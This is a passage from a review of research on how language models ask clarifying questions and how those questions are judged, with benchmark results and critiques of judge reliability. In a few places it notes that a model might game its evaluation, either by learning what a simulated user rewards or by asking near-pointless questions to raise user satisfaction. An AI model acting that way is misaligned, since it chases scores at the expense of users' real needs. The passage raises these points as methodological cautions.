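Scores from people using the same scale correlated with the judge's at 0.658, so the two sets share about 43% of their variance. People gave more extreme scores, but both they and the judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first. This is moderate agreement on how to apply the scale. If people, like the judge, could see the golden question, their agreement doesn't show whether that question was the right one to ask.

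In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025) instead gave their judge the user's true intent. Three separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ask the questions, play the user and judge the finished conversation. The tasks concern supply chains. In one, the user asks "What is the forecast?" but wants next month's sales forecast for one product at one warehouse.

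The judge scores several qualities from 1 to 5. Its relevance score comes close to measuring targeting, since a question must help resolve the ambiguities and address "the actual source of confusion". The completeness score drops by a point for each necessary detail the assistant failed to ask about. Over 200 conversations, relevance averaged 4.48 and completeness 4.15.

The researchers compared the judge's completeness scores with those of one person, a co-author of the paper, on 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.87. Completeness is easier to score than relevance because the judge can compare the conversation with the details in the true request. They didn't compare the judge's relevance scores with a person's, and they describe the check as preliminary.

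### AGENT-CQ and its simulated crowd

In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate a group of raters with a single model. Their CrowdLLM consists of three copies of GPT-4o, one instructed to be strict, one typical and one lenient. Each copy scores a question from 1 to 10 on clarification, relevance to the topic, specificity, usefulness, clarity, complexity and overall quality. The final score is the average of the three.

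They used it to compare questions for ambiguous web searches from ClariQ, the 2020 competition dataset. The questions came from five sources:

- the people who wrote ClariQ's original questions;
- GPT-Baseline, in which GPT-4 follows a fixed prompt;
- GPT-Temp, in which GPT-4 writes candidates with increasing amounts of randomness;
- GPT-Facet, in which GPT-3.5 lists aspects of the search and GPT-4 writes a question about each;
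- Llama 3.1 8B, which also starts from GPT-3.5's list.

A language model also scored candidate questions for relevance and their potential to clarify, and the researchers kept the ten best per search.

The simulated judges agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement) between 0.75 and 0.97 for every quality and source. This isn't comparable to agreement between people, because three copies of a model have the same knowledge and tendencies. If GPT-4o overrates a certain style of question, all three judges probably will.

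Thirty Mechanical Turk workers ranked questions from the five sources for 200 searches, with three workers per search, as a check on the ratings. Both the workers and CrowdLLM ranked GPT-Temp first and the human-written questions last. The human-written questions had an average rank of 4 out of 5. The simulated judges differed on some of the middle places, and the strict one ranked GPT-Facet above GPT-Temp. The agreement between CrowdLLM and the workers is good evidence that CrowdLLM can distinguish the best source from the worst, but it doesn't show that CrowdLLM's score for a single question would match a person's.

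The judges' scores on different criteria may not be independent either. Usefulness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with overall quality, clarification 0.87 and clarity 0.85. Clearly worded questions thus tended to get high overall scores, and their clear wording may also have raised their usefulness scores. Complexity had almost no relation to overall quality (0.08), although a complicated question takes a real user longer to read.

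These later correlations also give some support to the 2024 finding about specific questions. Specificity had a substantial correlation with overall quality, at 0.73, but every other quality except complexity correlated more strongly. GPT-Facet excelled at specificity and still came behind GPT-Temp. So raters like specific questions but don't necessarily prefer the most specific one.

### Do model-written questions beat human ones?

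According to CrowdLLM, GPT-Temp's questions were twice as useful as the human ones. The form of the questions offers a possible explanation:

| Source | Average words | Yes/no questions | Multiple-choice questions | Usefulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.7 | 81% | 10% | 4.2 |
| GPT-Baseline | 10.7 | 70% | 22% | about 4.6 |
| GPT-Temp | 15.7 | 23% | 73% | 8.4 |

(The figure for GPT-Baseline comes from its reported distance from GPT-Temp.)

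GPT-Baseline's questions resembled the human ones in length, form and usefulness. GPT-Temp's questions, which mostly offered a choice of answers, were rated much more useful. A rater can easily see the value of "Are you looking for prices, reviews or repairs?", whereas "Would you like to see reviews?" helps little if the answer is no. GPT-Temp's higher ratings may therefore owe more to the form of its questions than to whether a person or a model wrote them. GPT-Facet also wrote mostly multiple-choice questions and often came second.

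The researchers then tested whether the questions improved search results. They added each question and a reply simulated by GPT-3.5 to the original query, then ranked the documents with BM25, which matches words, and with three trained neural networks. The table shows nDCG for the top ten results.

| Search system | Human questions, simulated replies | GPT-Baseline, simulated replies | GPT-Temp, simulated replies | Human questions, human replies |
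|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.280 | 0.276 | 0.298 | 0.296 |
| BERT | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.498 | 0.412 |
| T5 | 0.629 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.638 |
| Llama-Ranker | 0.622 | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.629 |

Siro and colleagues report seven measures for each search system. With simulated replies, GPT-Temp's questions beat the human ones in 25 of the 28 comparisons, which is evidence that model-written questions can be better than human ones. For GPT-Baseline, the result depends on the search system. Its questions beat the human ones in most of the comparisons with the neural networks, but with BM25 the human questions were better on all seven measures.

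The search input may also have favored GPT-Temp. It included the text of the question, at least for the neural systems, so a question that lists prices, reviews and repairs adds three search terms before the user has said anything. (The description of BM25 mentions only the reply.)

The published figures are also inconsistent. Under mean reciprocal rank, a search scores 1 if the first result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant result is in second place, and so on. The average can't be lower than the share of searches whose first result is relevant, but for T5 with GPT-Temp's questions, the reported average is 0.245 and the reported share is 0.569. Some of the measures must have been calculated with different definitions or data, and it isn't clear which comparisons this affects.

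### Raters who don't know what the user wants

A rater who sees only "list the top earners" and a question about bonuses can judge whether some user might want to be asked it, but not whether this user cares about bonuses or whether anyone in the database received one. So the rating measures how plausible the question is. It is unclear how much the workers knew in Siro and colleagues' ranking task. According to one description, they saw the search and the five questions, while another description also includes the user's information need.

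A second test in the same paper shows how this can go wrong. It uses ShARC, a collection of questions about official rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. Its human-written clarifying questions mostly check a condition in the relevant rule, and 99% of them need only a yes or no. The models received the user's question but not the rule, so they had to guess what might matter. Yet CrowdLLM rated GPT-5.1's questions 9.2 for usefulness and the human ones 6.9.

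Suppose someone asks "Can I get this benefit?" and the rule depends only on age. The answer to "Are you over 65?" is then enough to decide. To a rater who hasn't read the rule, "What is your employment situation: employed, self-employed or retired?" may look more thoughtful. If CrowdLLM didn't see the rules either, its preference is weak evidence of which questions would lead to a correct decision. The researchers didn't measure whether the questions on ShARC led to correct answers, and no people rated those questions.

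Plausibility still has some value. The model doesn't have access to the hidden intent either, so it shouldn't be expected to ask only about what this particular user cares about. A rater without the intent in effect estimates a question's average value over the users who might have sent the request. This estimate can be good if the rater knows such users and can see the same files or data as the model. A crowdworker who reads one line of text usually knows much less.

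Telling the rater the user's true intent introduces hindsight bias. In the supply-chain tasks, some users want a forecast for all sites. If the assistant asks "Which site?", a judge given this intent may rate the question as pointless, although it was sensible before the user replied. As with realised information gain, averaging over several possible intents would help, but that again requires a list of them.

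### Do higher ratings go with better results?

There is little evidence that individual questions with higher ratings lead to better search results. *AGENT-CQ* has both ratings and search results, but it compares them by question source, and only three of the five sources were in the search experiment. GPT-Temp came first in the ratings and in most of the search measures. The order of the other two depended on the search system. Three sources are too few to establish a relationship, especially when their questions also differ in length and form. A stronger test would check whether the higher-rated of two questions for the same search leads to better results.

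The paper's ratings of replies show that quality ratings can fail to predict search results. CrowdLLM preferred simulated replies to human ones for overall quality, by 53% to 46%, and people did too, by 42% to 40%. But the human replies gave better search results in 27 of 28 comparisons. A reply can read well without containing the words or details that the search needs, and the same could be true of a question.

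In the supply-chain study, failed conversations often had lower completeness scores, as one would hope. But the same judge scored both completeness and success using the same true request, so a mistake in one score would probably appear in the other.

The experiment by Deng and colleagues with customer-service agents is more direct. When they used a judge's ratings to reward the question-asking model, the agent completed slightly fewer tasks than with no questions. The experiment used one judge and one set of tasks, but it suggests that better-rated questions don't necessarily lead to better results.

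### When the user is the rater

Users know what they want, which helps them rate an assistant's clarifying questions, but being asked those questions can change how they judge what follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied this in an experiment with 180 people, 90 in each of two groups. One group answered two clarifying questions before the assistant gave its recommendation, while the other got a recommendation straight away.

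Each person worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as buying a car or arranging a dinner. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the assistant didn't know. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant didn't know whether the user preferred to install it or have someone else do it. The clarifying questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts.

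Each person received three recommendations. One met every requirement, and the other two broke one requirement each. For people who had answered questions, one mistake was in a part that a question had covered, and the other was in the part that no question had covered. The recommendations always respected the preferences these people had given. In the lock scenario, for instance, a recommendation might offer the professional installation the user asked for, but ten days later.

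The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent less time checking the recommendations, made fewer follow-up requests and more often accepted recommendations unchanged, including ones with a mistake. Their general trust in the assistant was no different. Within this group, people were more likely to accept a mistake, and less likely to point it out, when it was in a part of the recommendation that a question had addressed.

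The experiment can't fully separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a personalised answer. Only the people who answered questions got recommendations fitted to their preferences, and seeing their wishes respected may have made them less careful. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say they study the two together, as users normally encounter them.

A high satisfaction rating after a clarifying question doesn't show that the result is right, and users' acceptance of the result isn't a safe substitute for checking it. All the questions in the experiment were reasonable, since two researchers had rated several candidates for each part and kept the best. It is still unknown whether pointless questions would have the same effect. If they do, an assistant could raise its satisfaction ratings by asking almost any question.

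## Generic and bundled questions

A model can be right to ask a clarifying question but word it badly. A generic question doesn't specify what is ambiguous, so the user has to guess what information to give. A bundled question covers several ambiguities in one turn, so the user has more to answer and the evaluator has to decide how many questions to count.

### What a generic question brings back

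*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* gives an example from its financial data. A table lists a company's deferred tax assets for 2018 and 2019. The user asks for the operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future taxes) and means the 2019 figure. A model that relied on prompting alone asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, which the user had already said, and the model gave a wrong total of 131,028. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, received the date and gave the correct figure, 73,260.

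The first question should score little or no information gain in CIGAsk, because a reply that only repeats the request shouldn't make the correct answer more probable. But the simulated user is stricter than most people, and a person with the table open might have added the year. The paper doesn't report how often prompted models ask such questions, so the example shows only how a generic question can fail.

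### What matters and what users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which questions help a coding agent. They read expert comments on 112 badly underspecified software issues (bug reports and similar requests) and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 other issues three times each, leaving out randomly chosen categories of information. On a sample of 700 rewrites, the agent solved 23.7% of the tasks, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

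To estimate which categories mattered most, the researchers trained a model to predict success from the information available, then used Shapley values to divide each prediction among its inputs. The table shows these values, scaled to total 100%, and how three models later distributed their questions. CLARITI is a small model the researchers trained to ask about what matters.

| Missing information | Share of importance | GPT-5 Nano's questions | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
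|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and other signs of the failure | 34.0% | 6.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the change | 18.4% | 29.9% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and environment | 16.3% | 11.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 14.3% | 24.7% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 10.5% | 24.1% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 6.5% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

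An error message often names the file or line where a program failed, which may be why it helps so much. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative, and the researchers call it an indicative trend.

They also argue that the details people omit most often aren't the ones that matter most, but the paper contradicts itself on this. In the text, expected behaviour was missing from 65% of the underspecified issues and error information from 33%, while the table of categories swaps the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly missing and the most important. The argument still holds for software versions, which were missing from only 3% of issues but rank third in importance.

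A question about something important is still useless if the user can't answer it. In one study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano wrote questions about 500 shortened issues, and GPT-5 judged each question against the full issue. A question counted as answerable if only the full issue contained the answer, redundant if the shortened issue already contained it, and unanswerable if neither did.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that answerable questions tended to ask for things a user could copy, observe or run. They contrast "Share the stack trace" with "What is the middleware execution order?" Answerable questions also asked for precise values and small pieces of information, such as a ten-line script instead of a description of the whole architecture.

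This explains why very generic and very technical questions both don't help much. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer, but the user may say more about the expected behaviour when the agent needs the error message. An answer to "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" would be useful, but most users have no way to see that state. The study tested only part of this explanation, since it compared answerable questions with unanswerable ones and didn't test generic questions separately.

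The full issue is also an imperfect guide to what a user knows. In one example, GPT-5 Nano asked whether unwanted spaces in a PDF also appeared in the HTML version. The judge labelled the question unanswerable, although the user could have opened the HTML page to check.

### Training against generic questions

CLARITI started from Qwen3-8B. After a first round of training on example questions, it often asked about details already in the issue or reused question templates. The researchers then trained it further with a reward based on four equally weighted criteria: avoiding redundant questions, avoiding generic or repetitive ones, asking answerable questions, and asking about important categories. A set of questions that failed one criterion received no reward for the later ones.

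The second part offers a way to detect generic questions without a reference list. It compares a model's questions about one issue with its questions about others:

diversity = 1 − similar questions / all questions

A question that would fit almost any issue lowers the score, which penalizes some good questions that fit many issues. "Which version of Python are you using?" is specific and easy to answer, but a model that asks it whenever the version is missing will look repetitive.

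The researchers tested the questions on 250 issues, with the same coding agent each time. Simulated replies came from the full issue.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Share of gap closed | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 38% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 69% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 75% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
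| CLARITI without the reward for answerability | 24.4% | 10% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the reward for importance | 32.0% | 50% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| Full issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | 100% | – | – |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5, solving three more issues, and asked 41% fewer questions. The paper reports that CLARITI reached 88% of the performance achieved with full information, but by the same calculation, asking no questions reaches 54%.

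The version trained without the answerability reward solved slightly more tasks than the agent did with no questions, so its results don't support the conclusion Vijayvargiya and colleagues draw from them, that unanswerable questions harm the agent. Answerability as the judge measured it doesn't explain the results well either. The two reduced versions of CLARITI each asked about 0.85 answerable questions per issue, but one solved 24% of the tasks and the other 32%. The published comparison doesn't include a version without the penalty for generic questions, so we don't know how much that penalty helped.

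### More questions, but not better ones

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether telling a model to ask more questions also improves them. Its benchmark, VagueBench, starts from complete requests that people sent to a commercial assistant. One version of each request hides what the user wants done. Another also hides most of the details, so that a request for a restaurant with a particular location, budget and occasion becomes "Palo Alto Japanese food". A simulated user reveals a hidden item only when a question matches it.

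Zhang and colleagues measure the number of hidden items recovered per turn, counting only conversations in which the model asked something. These are the results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 250 requests of each kind:

| Version | Asked when only the goal was hidden | Items per turn | Asked when details were hidden too | Items per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instructions | 1.6% | 0.08 | 2.0% | 0.37 |
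| Told to ask questions | 38.4% | 0.22 | 47.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 0.76 | 91.2% | 0.87 |

With details hidden, the instruction made the model ask far more often, but it still recovered an average of only 0.38 items per turn. A successful turn recovers at least one item, so on average at least 62% of the turns in a conversation recovered nothing. The comparison with the unprompted model is weak because 2.0% of 250 requests is only five conversations. For the same reason, the scores of the other unprompted models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are weak evidence of the quality of their questions. The evidence for the prompted model's low yield is stronger because it comes from 118 conversations.

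The researchers' training method, DialogGRPO, rewards questions for the hidden items they recover and for how complete a final answer they allow. It raised the yield to 0.87, but the model may have partly learned what the simulated user gives credit for, because training used the same kind of simulated user.

A turn may recover no hidden information because the model asked a generic question, asked a specific question about something that wasn't hidden, or repeated an earlier question. VagueBench doesn't separate these cases, so it shows that many questions were unproductive but not how many were generic.

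A broad question is sometimes the right one. If the user writes "Help me work on this article", the task itself is unclear, so "What would you like me to do with it?" is a well-aimed question. VagueBench instructs its simulated user to reveal the goal in reply to this kind of question. The same question would be useless if the user had asked for a summary and left out only its length. An evaluator therefore can't identify generic questions from their wording alone.

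### How the measures count a bundled question

In the running example, a model could ask about both ambiguities at once: "Do you mean salary alone or salary plus bonus, and do you want five people or ten?" The table compares this with asking two separate questions, assuming that the user answers everything clearly. The exception is HiL-Bench, whose rules give a question credit for at most one ambiguity and return only one answer.

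| Measure | One bundled turn | Two separate turns |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall under HiL-Bench's rules | 100% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| Precision and recall if every matching ambiguity counts | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Items recovered per turn, as in VagueBench | 2 | 1 |
| Expected information gain per turn | 1.47 bits | 0.73 bits |
| Value of the information, less 0.3 for each turn | 1.20 | 0.90 |

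The bundled question scores worse than two separate questions on the first measure, the same on the second and better on the other three. The scores on the last two measures differ only because of the number of turns, since both approaches gain 1.47 bits and avoid an expected loss of 1.5 in total.

VagueBench is designed to reward bundling. When a question matches several hidden items, the simulated user reveals them all, and Zhang and colleagues describe part of their training reward as an incentive to ask about several items in one question. The trained model still recovered less than one item per turn on average.

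RegretBench, by Ta and colleagues, maps each question to the closest single ambiguity, so a model that bundles two questions into one may get credit for only one of them. Bundling also wouldn't reduce the penalty much, because the penalty depends mainly on how many words the model writes rather than how many turns it takes.

Bundling can also hide irrelevant questions. Suppose the model adds "and which font should the list use?" to the bundled question. If the evaluator counts the turn as one question, it still matches a listed ambiguity and precision stays at 100%. If the evaluator counts each question separately, only two of the three match and precision falls to 67%.

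### When the user answers only part

A user may reply to a bundled question with just "ten". That settles the length of the list and provides 1 bit of information, but leaves the meaning of "earnings" open. A reply such as "the first one" is worse, because it could refer to either half of the question.

Suppose half of users answer both parts, and the rest answer one part chosen at random. The expected gain is

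0.5 × 1.47 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.47 = 1.10 bits

This is less than the full 1.47 bits but slightly more than the 1 bit from asking only about length. If fewer than about 36% of users answered both parts, asking only about length would gain more information in one turn. (As before, the proportions are invented.) A partial reply also does more harm if the model fails to detect that the user skipped part of the question.

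A simulated user that always answers every part will therefore overrate bundled questions, while one that always answers a single part will underrate them.

### Splitting before scoring

An evaluator can remove much of the inconsistency by splitting each turn into single questions before scoring it:

1. Divide the turn into questions that each ask about one point.
2. Match each of these with the reference list, and compute precision and recall from the parts.
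3. Check which parts the user's reply actually answered.
4. Report the number of turns separately.

In the running example, the bundled turn then has two matching questions, just as two separate turns would, and the added question about the font counts as an error. Hu and colleagues count decisions instead of questions, which has much the same effect.

Evaluators have to split questions by the ambiguities they ask about, not by punctuation. For example, "Which city and what occasion?" has one question mark but asks about two ambiguities, while "Salary alone, or salary plus bonus?" offers two options but asks about only one. If a language model does the splitting, someone should check a sample of the splits, since a model that splits too finely will make single questions look bundled.

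The information gains from the parts of a bundled question don't always add up to the gain from the whole. The ambiguities in the running example are independent, so gains of 1.00 and 0.47 bits add up to 1.47 bits. But suppose everyone who wants five names means salary and everyone who wants ten means salary plus bonus. Either answer would then reveal the other, and adding the two gains would count the same information twice. The evaluator should compute the gain from the whole reply, or credit the second part only with what it adds to the first.

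### How often models bundle

Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, come closest to measuring a rate. They studied interviews in which software analysts ask people what they need from, for example, an apartment-finding app. They drew on earlier research to list fourteen mistakes that interviewers make when following up on an answer.

Five of the mistakes are failures to pursue hidden assumptions, alternatives, unclear statements, contradictions, and knowledge the interviewee hasn't put into words. The other nine concern the question itself. It may be generic, too long, full of jargon, too technical, or unsuited to the person. It may ask the interviewee to design the solution, or mix several kinds of requirements. It may also be so vague that it has several meanings or no reasonable meaning.

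The researchers tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When they told it to avoid one mistake at a time, people judged that its question avoided the mistake better than a human analyst's in 68% of 128 comparisons. When they told it to avoid all fourteen mistakes at once, only one of the 30 questions it wrote did so. GPT-4o avoided generic questions 96.7% of the time, but 40% of its questions mixed several requirements.

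That 40% is a rough estimate, because GPT-4o judged its own questions and flagged this mistake more often than the human analyst did. Among 30 questions from the original interviews, GPT-4o flagged twelve for mixing requirements and the analyst flagged seven. Twelve of 30 is also 40%, so by GPT-4o's judgment it bundled requirements as often as the human interviewers did. The instructions may also have encouraged bundling, because they called for a single question to pursue alternatives, assumptions and contradictions.

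The evidence for newer models is mostly examples. In the issue about PDF spacing, one of GPT-5 Nano's questions asked about the build workflow, the commands, any Makefile, the order of file conversions and any custom scripts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues criticise the effort this demands, but their scoring gives the whole question one label, "answerable". Their count of questions per issue therefore doesn't show how much each model asked of the user.

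*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI interviewers in much more detail, including studies with 450 people. It counts leading questions and unclear ones, but its list of measures has no separate count of bundled questions. There is therefore little evidence that current models bundle too much.

People may answer only part of a bundled question. Shen and colleagues describe an interviewer who asks about two topics, hears about only one, and has to ask about the other again. They use this example to explain how they labelled follow-up questions and don't report how often it happened.

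### The case for bundling

Bundling questions saves turns. If a coding agent asks all five of its questions before starting an hour of work, the user can answer them and leave instead of staying nearby in case it stops to ask. *Asking What Matters* puts all the questions before the work, so even CLARITI's short, simple questions reach the user as one bundle.

Combining questions into fewer turns can also make minor points worth asking about. In the running example, when each question meant a loss of 0.7 to the user, the model did best to ask about earnings and guess the length. If the 0.7 is instead the loss from each interruption, however many questions it contains, also asking about length adds no loss and avoids another expected loss of 0.5. The real added loss must lie between 0 and 0.7, since a longer question takes more time to read and answer.

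*Claw-Eval* (2026) compared 13 models on 38 simulated consultations in which the user reveals important information gradually. The average number of rounds had almost no correlation with success (0.07), while a score for how well aimed and logically ordered the questions were had a correlation of 0.87. This doesn't prove that better questions caused the success, because stronger models may be better at both asking and solving. But it suggests that evaluators shouldn't treat a low number of rounds as a sign of good questions.

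Bundling works best when the answers don't affect what else the model needs to ask. Suppose "earnings" might include bonuses, in which case the model would also need to ask which year's bonuses to count. With the probabilities used before, nine users in ten mean salary alone and wouldn't need the second question, so the model should ask about earnings first and wait for the reply.

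## Irrelevant questions, and decisive ones left unasked

A clarifying question can ask about one specific point and still not help. The user may be unable to answer it, or the answer may settle a point that makes no difference and leave the important one open. Hu and colleagues illustrate the second problem with the request "Which districts had the most withdrawals?", which could refer to the number of withdrawals or the total amount of money withdrawn.

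Suppose one district had 900 withdrawals worth 2 million in total, and another had 400 worth 5 million. A model asks how to break ties and handle missing values. Both questions are relevant because either choice could change the answer on some data, but this data has no ties or missing values, so the replies change nothing. The model doesn't ask whether to rank the districts by number of withdrawals or by total value. It ranks them by number when the user wanted value, so it names the wrong district.

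If the reference list contains all three points, the model's precision is 100%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 80%. These scores are high even though the conversation ended with the wrong district. The model asked relevant questions but not the decisive one, which was about the point that determined whether the result was right.

### Clarify-Then-Search

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify-Then-Search*, measured how often models ask questions that get no usable answer. They took 518 detailed queries based on real searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and made a vaguer version of each by removing details such as time, place or criteria. In their example, "best universities for AI in Europe for master's study" becomes "best universities for AI". Each test then has four steps:

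1. The tested model sees only the vague query and writes one, two or three questions.
2. A simulated user with the full query answers each question, using only what that query states. If the query doesn't mention the point, the user replies "unknown".
3. A rewriter turns the vague query, the questions and the replies into a new query. It never sees the full query, and it must leave open anything the user called "unknown".
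4. WebDancer, an agent that searches the web and reads pages, answers the new query.

If the model asks "Which region are you asking about?" and the user replies "Europe", the new query can mention Europe, but it can't mention master's degrees unless the model also asks about the level of study.

To score the answers, the researchers first ran WebDancer once on each full query. From the evidence it found, a language model extracted a list of facts and weighted each from 1 to 3 by importance. A judge model then checks how many of these facts the new answer restores:

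restoration score = 100 × (weight of restored facts, with half credit for partly restored ones) / (weight of all facts)

Searching with the vague query alone scores 19.4. The table shows the scores after clarification, and how often a single question drew "unknown".

| Model | One question | Two questions | Three questions | "Unknown" with one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 62% |
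| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 | 70% |
| ERNIE-4.5-Turbo | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 62% |

All seven models' questions improved the search, and the improvement was statistically significant for each when the model asked one question. But in roughly two thirds of cases, that question produced no information the rewriter could use.

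A score of 26 is hard to judge because the published results don't include a fresh search with the full query, which would show what perfect questions could achieve. A second run of WebDancer might well find different facts from the first, so the highest realistic score is probably far below 100.

The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. GPT-5.2's single question gained 7.0 points with ERNIE as the judge, but only 2.1 with a GPT model and 2.4 with a Claude model. ERNIE's single question gained 4.0, 1.8 and 1.6 points with the same three judges. GPT-5.2 stayed ahead of ERNIE under all three, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that their conclusions are robust. This supports the order of the two models but not the size of the gains. They report this check only for the single-question setting. ERNIE's lead with three questions comes from a set-up in which ERNIE also simulates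 the user, rewrites the query, extracts the facts and judges the answers.

### Questions about region

Questions that asked only about a region or place did especially badly. When models could ask one question, these got the answer "unknown" between 75% of the time (Kimi) and 87% (Gemini). Kimi asked 48 of them in 518 conversations (9% of its questions), and Gemini asked 236 (46%). Including questions that combine region with something else raises the shares to 14% and 50%.

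Questions about region account for only some of the unanswered questions, though. By the published counts, the models' other questions got the answer "unknown" about 58% of the time. Kimi, which asked about region least often, had the highest rate of "unknown" answers on those other questions, at 66%.

The models seem to overrate questions about region. They are instructed to choose the questions with the highest expected information gain and to put the best one first. When Claude could ask three questions, it put one about region alone first for 203 of the 518 queries, and 85% of those questions got the answer "unknown". It put such a question second only 25 times and third 15 times. A model that expects every user to name a place will make this mistake repeatedly.

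However, the simulated user is part of the problem, because a real person searching for the rules on parental leave could say where they live even if their search didn't mention it. Even with that answer, the question couldn't raise the score, because the reference facts come from a search with no region in it. The high "unknown" rates therefore show only that the full queries seldom specified a region, which may still have often mattered to the people who typed them.

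The verdicts also depend on which model plays the user. When the researchers replaced that model with another, 11–14% of replies changed from "unknown" to a real answer or vice versa.

Ratings might not identify these questions either. "Which city are you in?" sounds natural and relevant, so simulated raters like those in AGENT-CQ might well rate it highly for usefulness.

### An answer can be worth very little

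Models that got answers more often didn't reliably score higher. Gemini received the reply "unknown" most often and Claude least often, yet the two scored almost the same with one question. Across the seven models, the correlation between the "unknown" rate and the improvement is only about −0.1.

A rough calculation shows how much the answers differed in value. Suppose that conversations ending in "unknown" leave the score unchanged, so that all the improvement comes from the others. Gemini gained 6.4 points on average and got an answer in 30% of conversations, so each of those answers was worth about 21 points. Qwen gained 3.1 points with answers in 38% of conversations, or about 8 points each. Qwen's users answered more often, but what they revealed helped the search less. (The rewriter may change a query's wording even without new information, so these are only estimates.)

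Huang and colleagues argue that extra questions help mainly by making it more likely that at least one gets an answer. The results for GPT-5.2 don't fit this well. The share of its conversations with at least one answer rose from 38% with one question to 81% with three, but its score stayed at about 26. ERNIE with three questions got at least one answer in only 61% of conversations, yet scored two points higher than GPT-5.2. That difference may be noise, because the researchers give no error margins for three questions. GPT-5.2's flat score still suggests that many of the additional answers didn't matter to the search.

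The results for two and three questions probably understate what a model could do in conversation. The paper describes the questions as turns, but the instructions require the model to write them all at once, so no model could respond to a first answer of "unknown" by asking about something else.

### Decisions that no question covered

A restoration score shows that something was missing but not what. Hu and colleagues trace each failure to the step where it began. They used BIRD-Pandas, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about 11 databases, which a model answers by writing a program with pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Their procedure separates three steps that usually happen together:

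1. Before writing any code, the model lists the decisions that it thinks the request leaves open. For each one it states what it would assume, what the alternatives are and why the request doesn't settle the matter, and then writes a question.
2. Another model answers the questions by consulting the benchmark's reference program. If a question is about the contents of the database, a query on the data supplies the answer.
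3. The first model writes its program, using the request, its questions and the answers.

All twelve models tested solved more tasks with the answers than without them. The smallest gain was 3.0 percentage points, for Llama 3 8B (from 13.2% to 16.2% of tasks solved), and the largest was 28.4 points, for GPT-5.4-mini (from 37.9% to 66.4%). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final result, 81.7%, up from 72.4%.

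Some of this gain could come from leakage, since the model that answers the questions can read the solution. Its instructions forbid it to give code or column names, but a similar ban didn't stop the simulated users in AmbiTab from leaking. Hu and colleagues found that about 93% of the answers fitted the questions at least partly, but they didn't check whether the answers gave away more than the questions asked for. If they did, the remaining failures would be more informative, because the models failed despite the extra help.

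For four models, the researchers looked at every task that still failed and found the first step at which the decisive choice got lost.

| Model | Solved without questions | Solved after answers | Failures: never asked | Failures: poor answer | Failures: answer ignored or misapplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 62.8% | 73.7% | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.1% | 75.0% | 67% | 10% | 23% |
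| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.9% | 77.8% | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 81.7% | 72% | 14% | 14% |

For three of the four models, most failures came from a decision the model never asked about. For Qwen3-Max, the fourth, this was still the most common cause if we count ignoring an answer and misapplying it as separate causes, as the paper does.

The percentages can make a good model look bad. Gemini's 72% is the highest in the column partly because it made few other mistakes. Gemini had the fewest failures, and it missed the decisive question in 203 of the 1,534 tasks (13%), while DeepSeek missed it in 258 (17%).

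The researchers' rule for classifying failures also gives priority to the first step, asking. If a model fails to ask about one decisive point and ignores the answer about another, the rule counts only the missing question. That makes sense for finding where a failure began, but the model might still have failed the task if it had asked that question.

Of the 1,409 remaining failures, 308 (22%) were tasks that the same model had solved without asking anything. Its own assumptions had been good enough, and the exchange made the result worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may settle the decisions it didn't ask about differently once it has seen the questions and answers. Some of the answers were also poor. It isn't obvious that asking more would have helped with these tasks.

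### Four relevant questions and a missing school

One case shows how a model can ask several good questions and still go wrong. The request was "Which school in Contra Costa has the highest number of test takers?" Qwen3.6-27B asked four things:

- whether to find the county in the table of test scores or to join it with the table of schools;
- how to resolve ties;
- which column of school names to show;
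- how to handle missing numbers of test takers.

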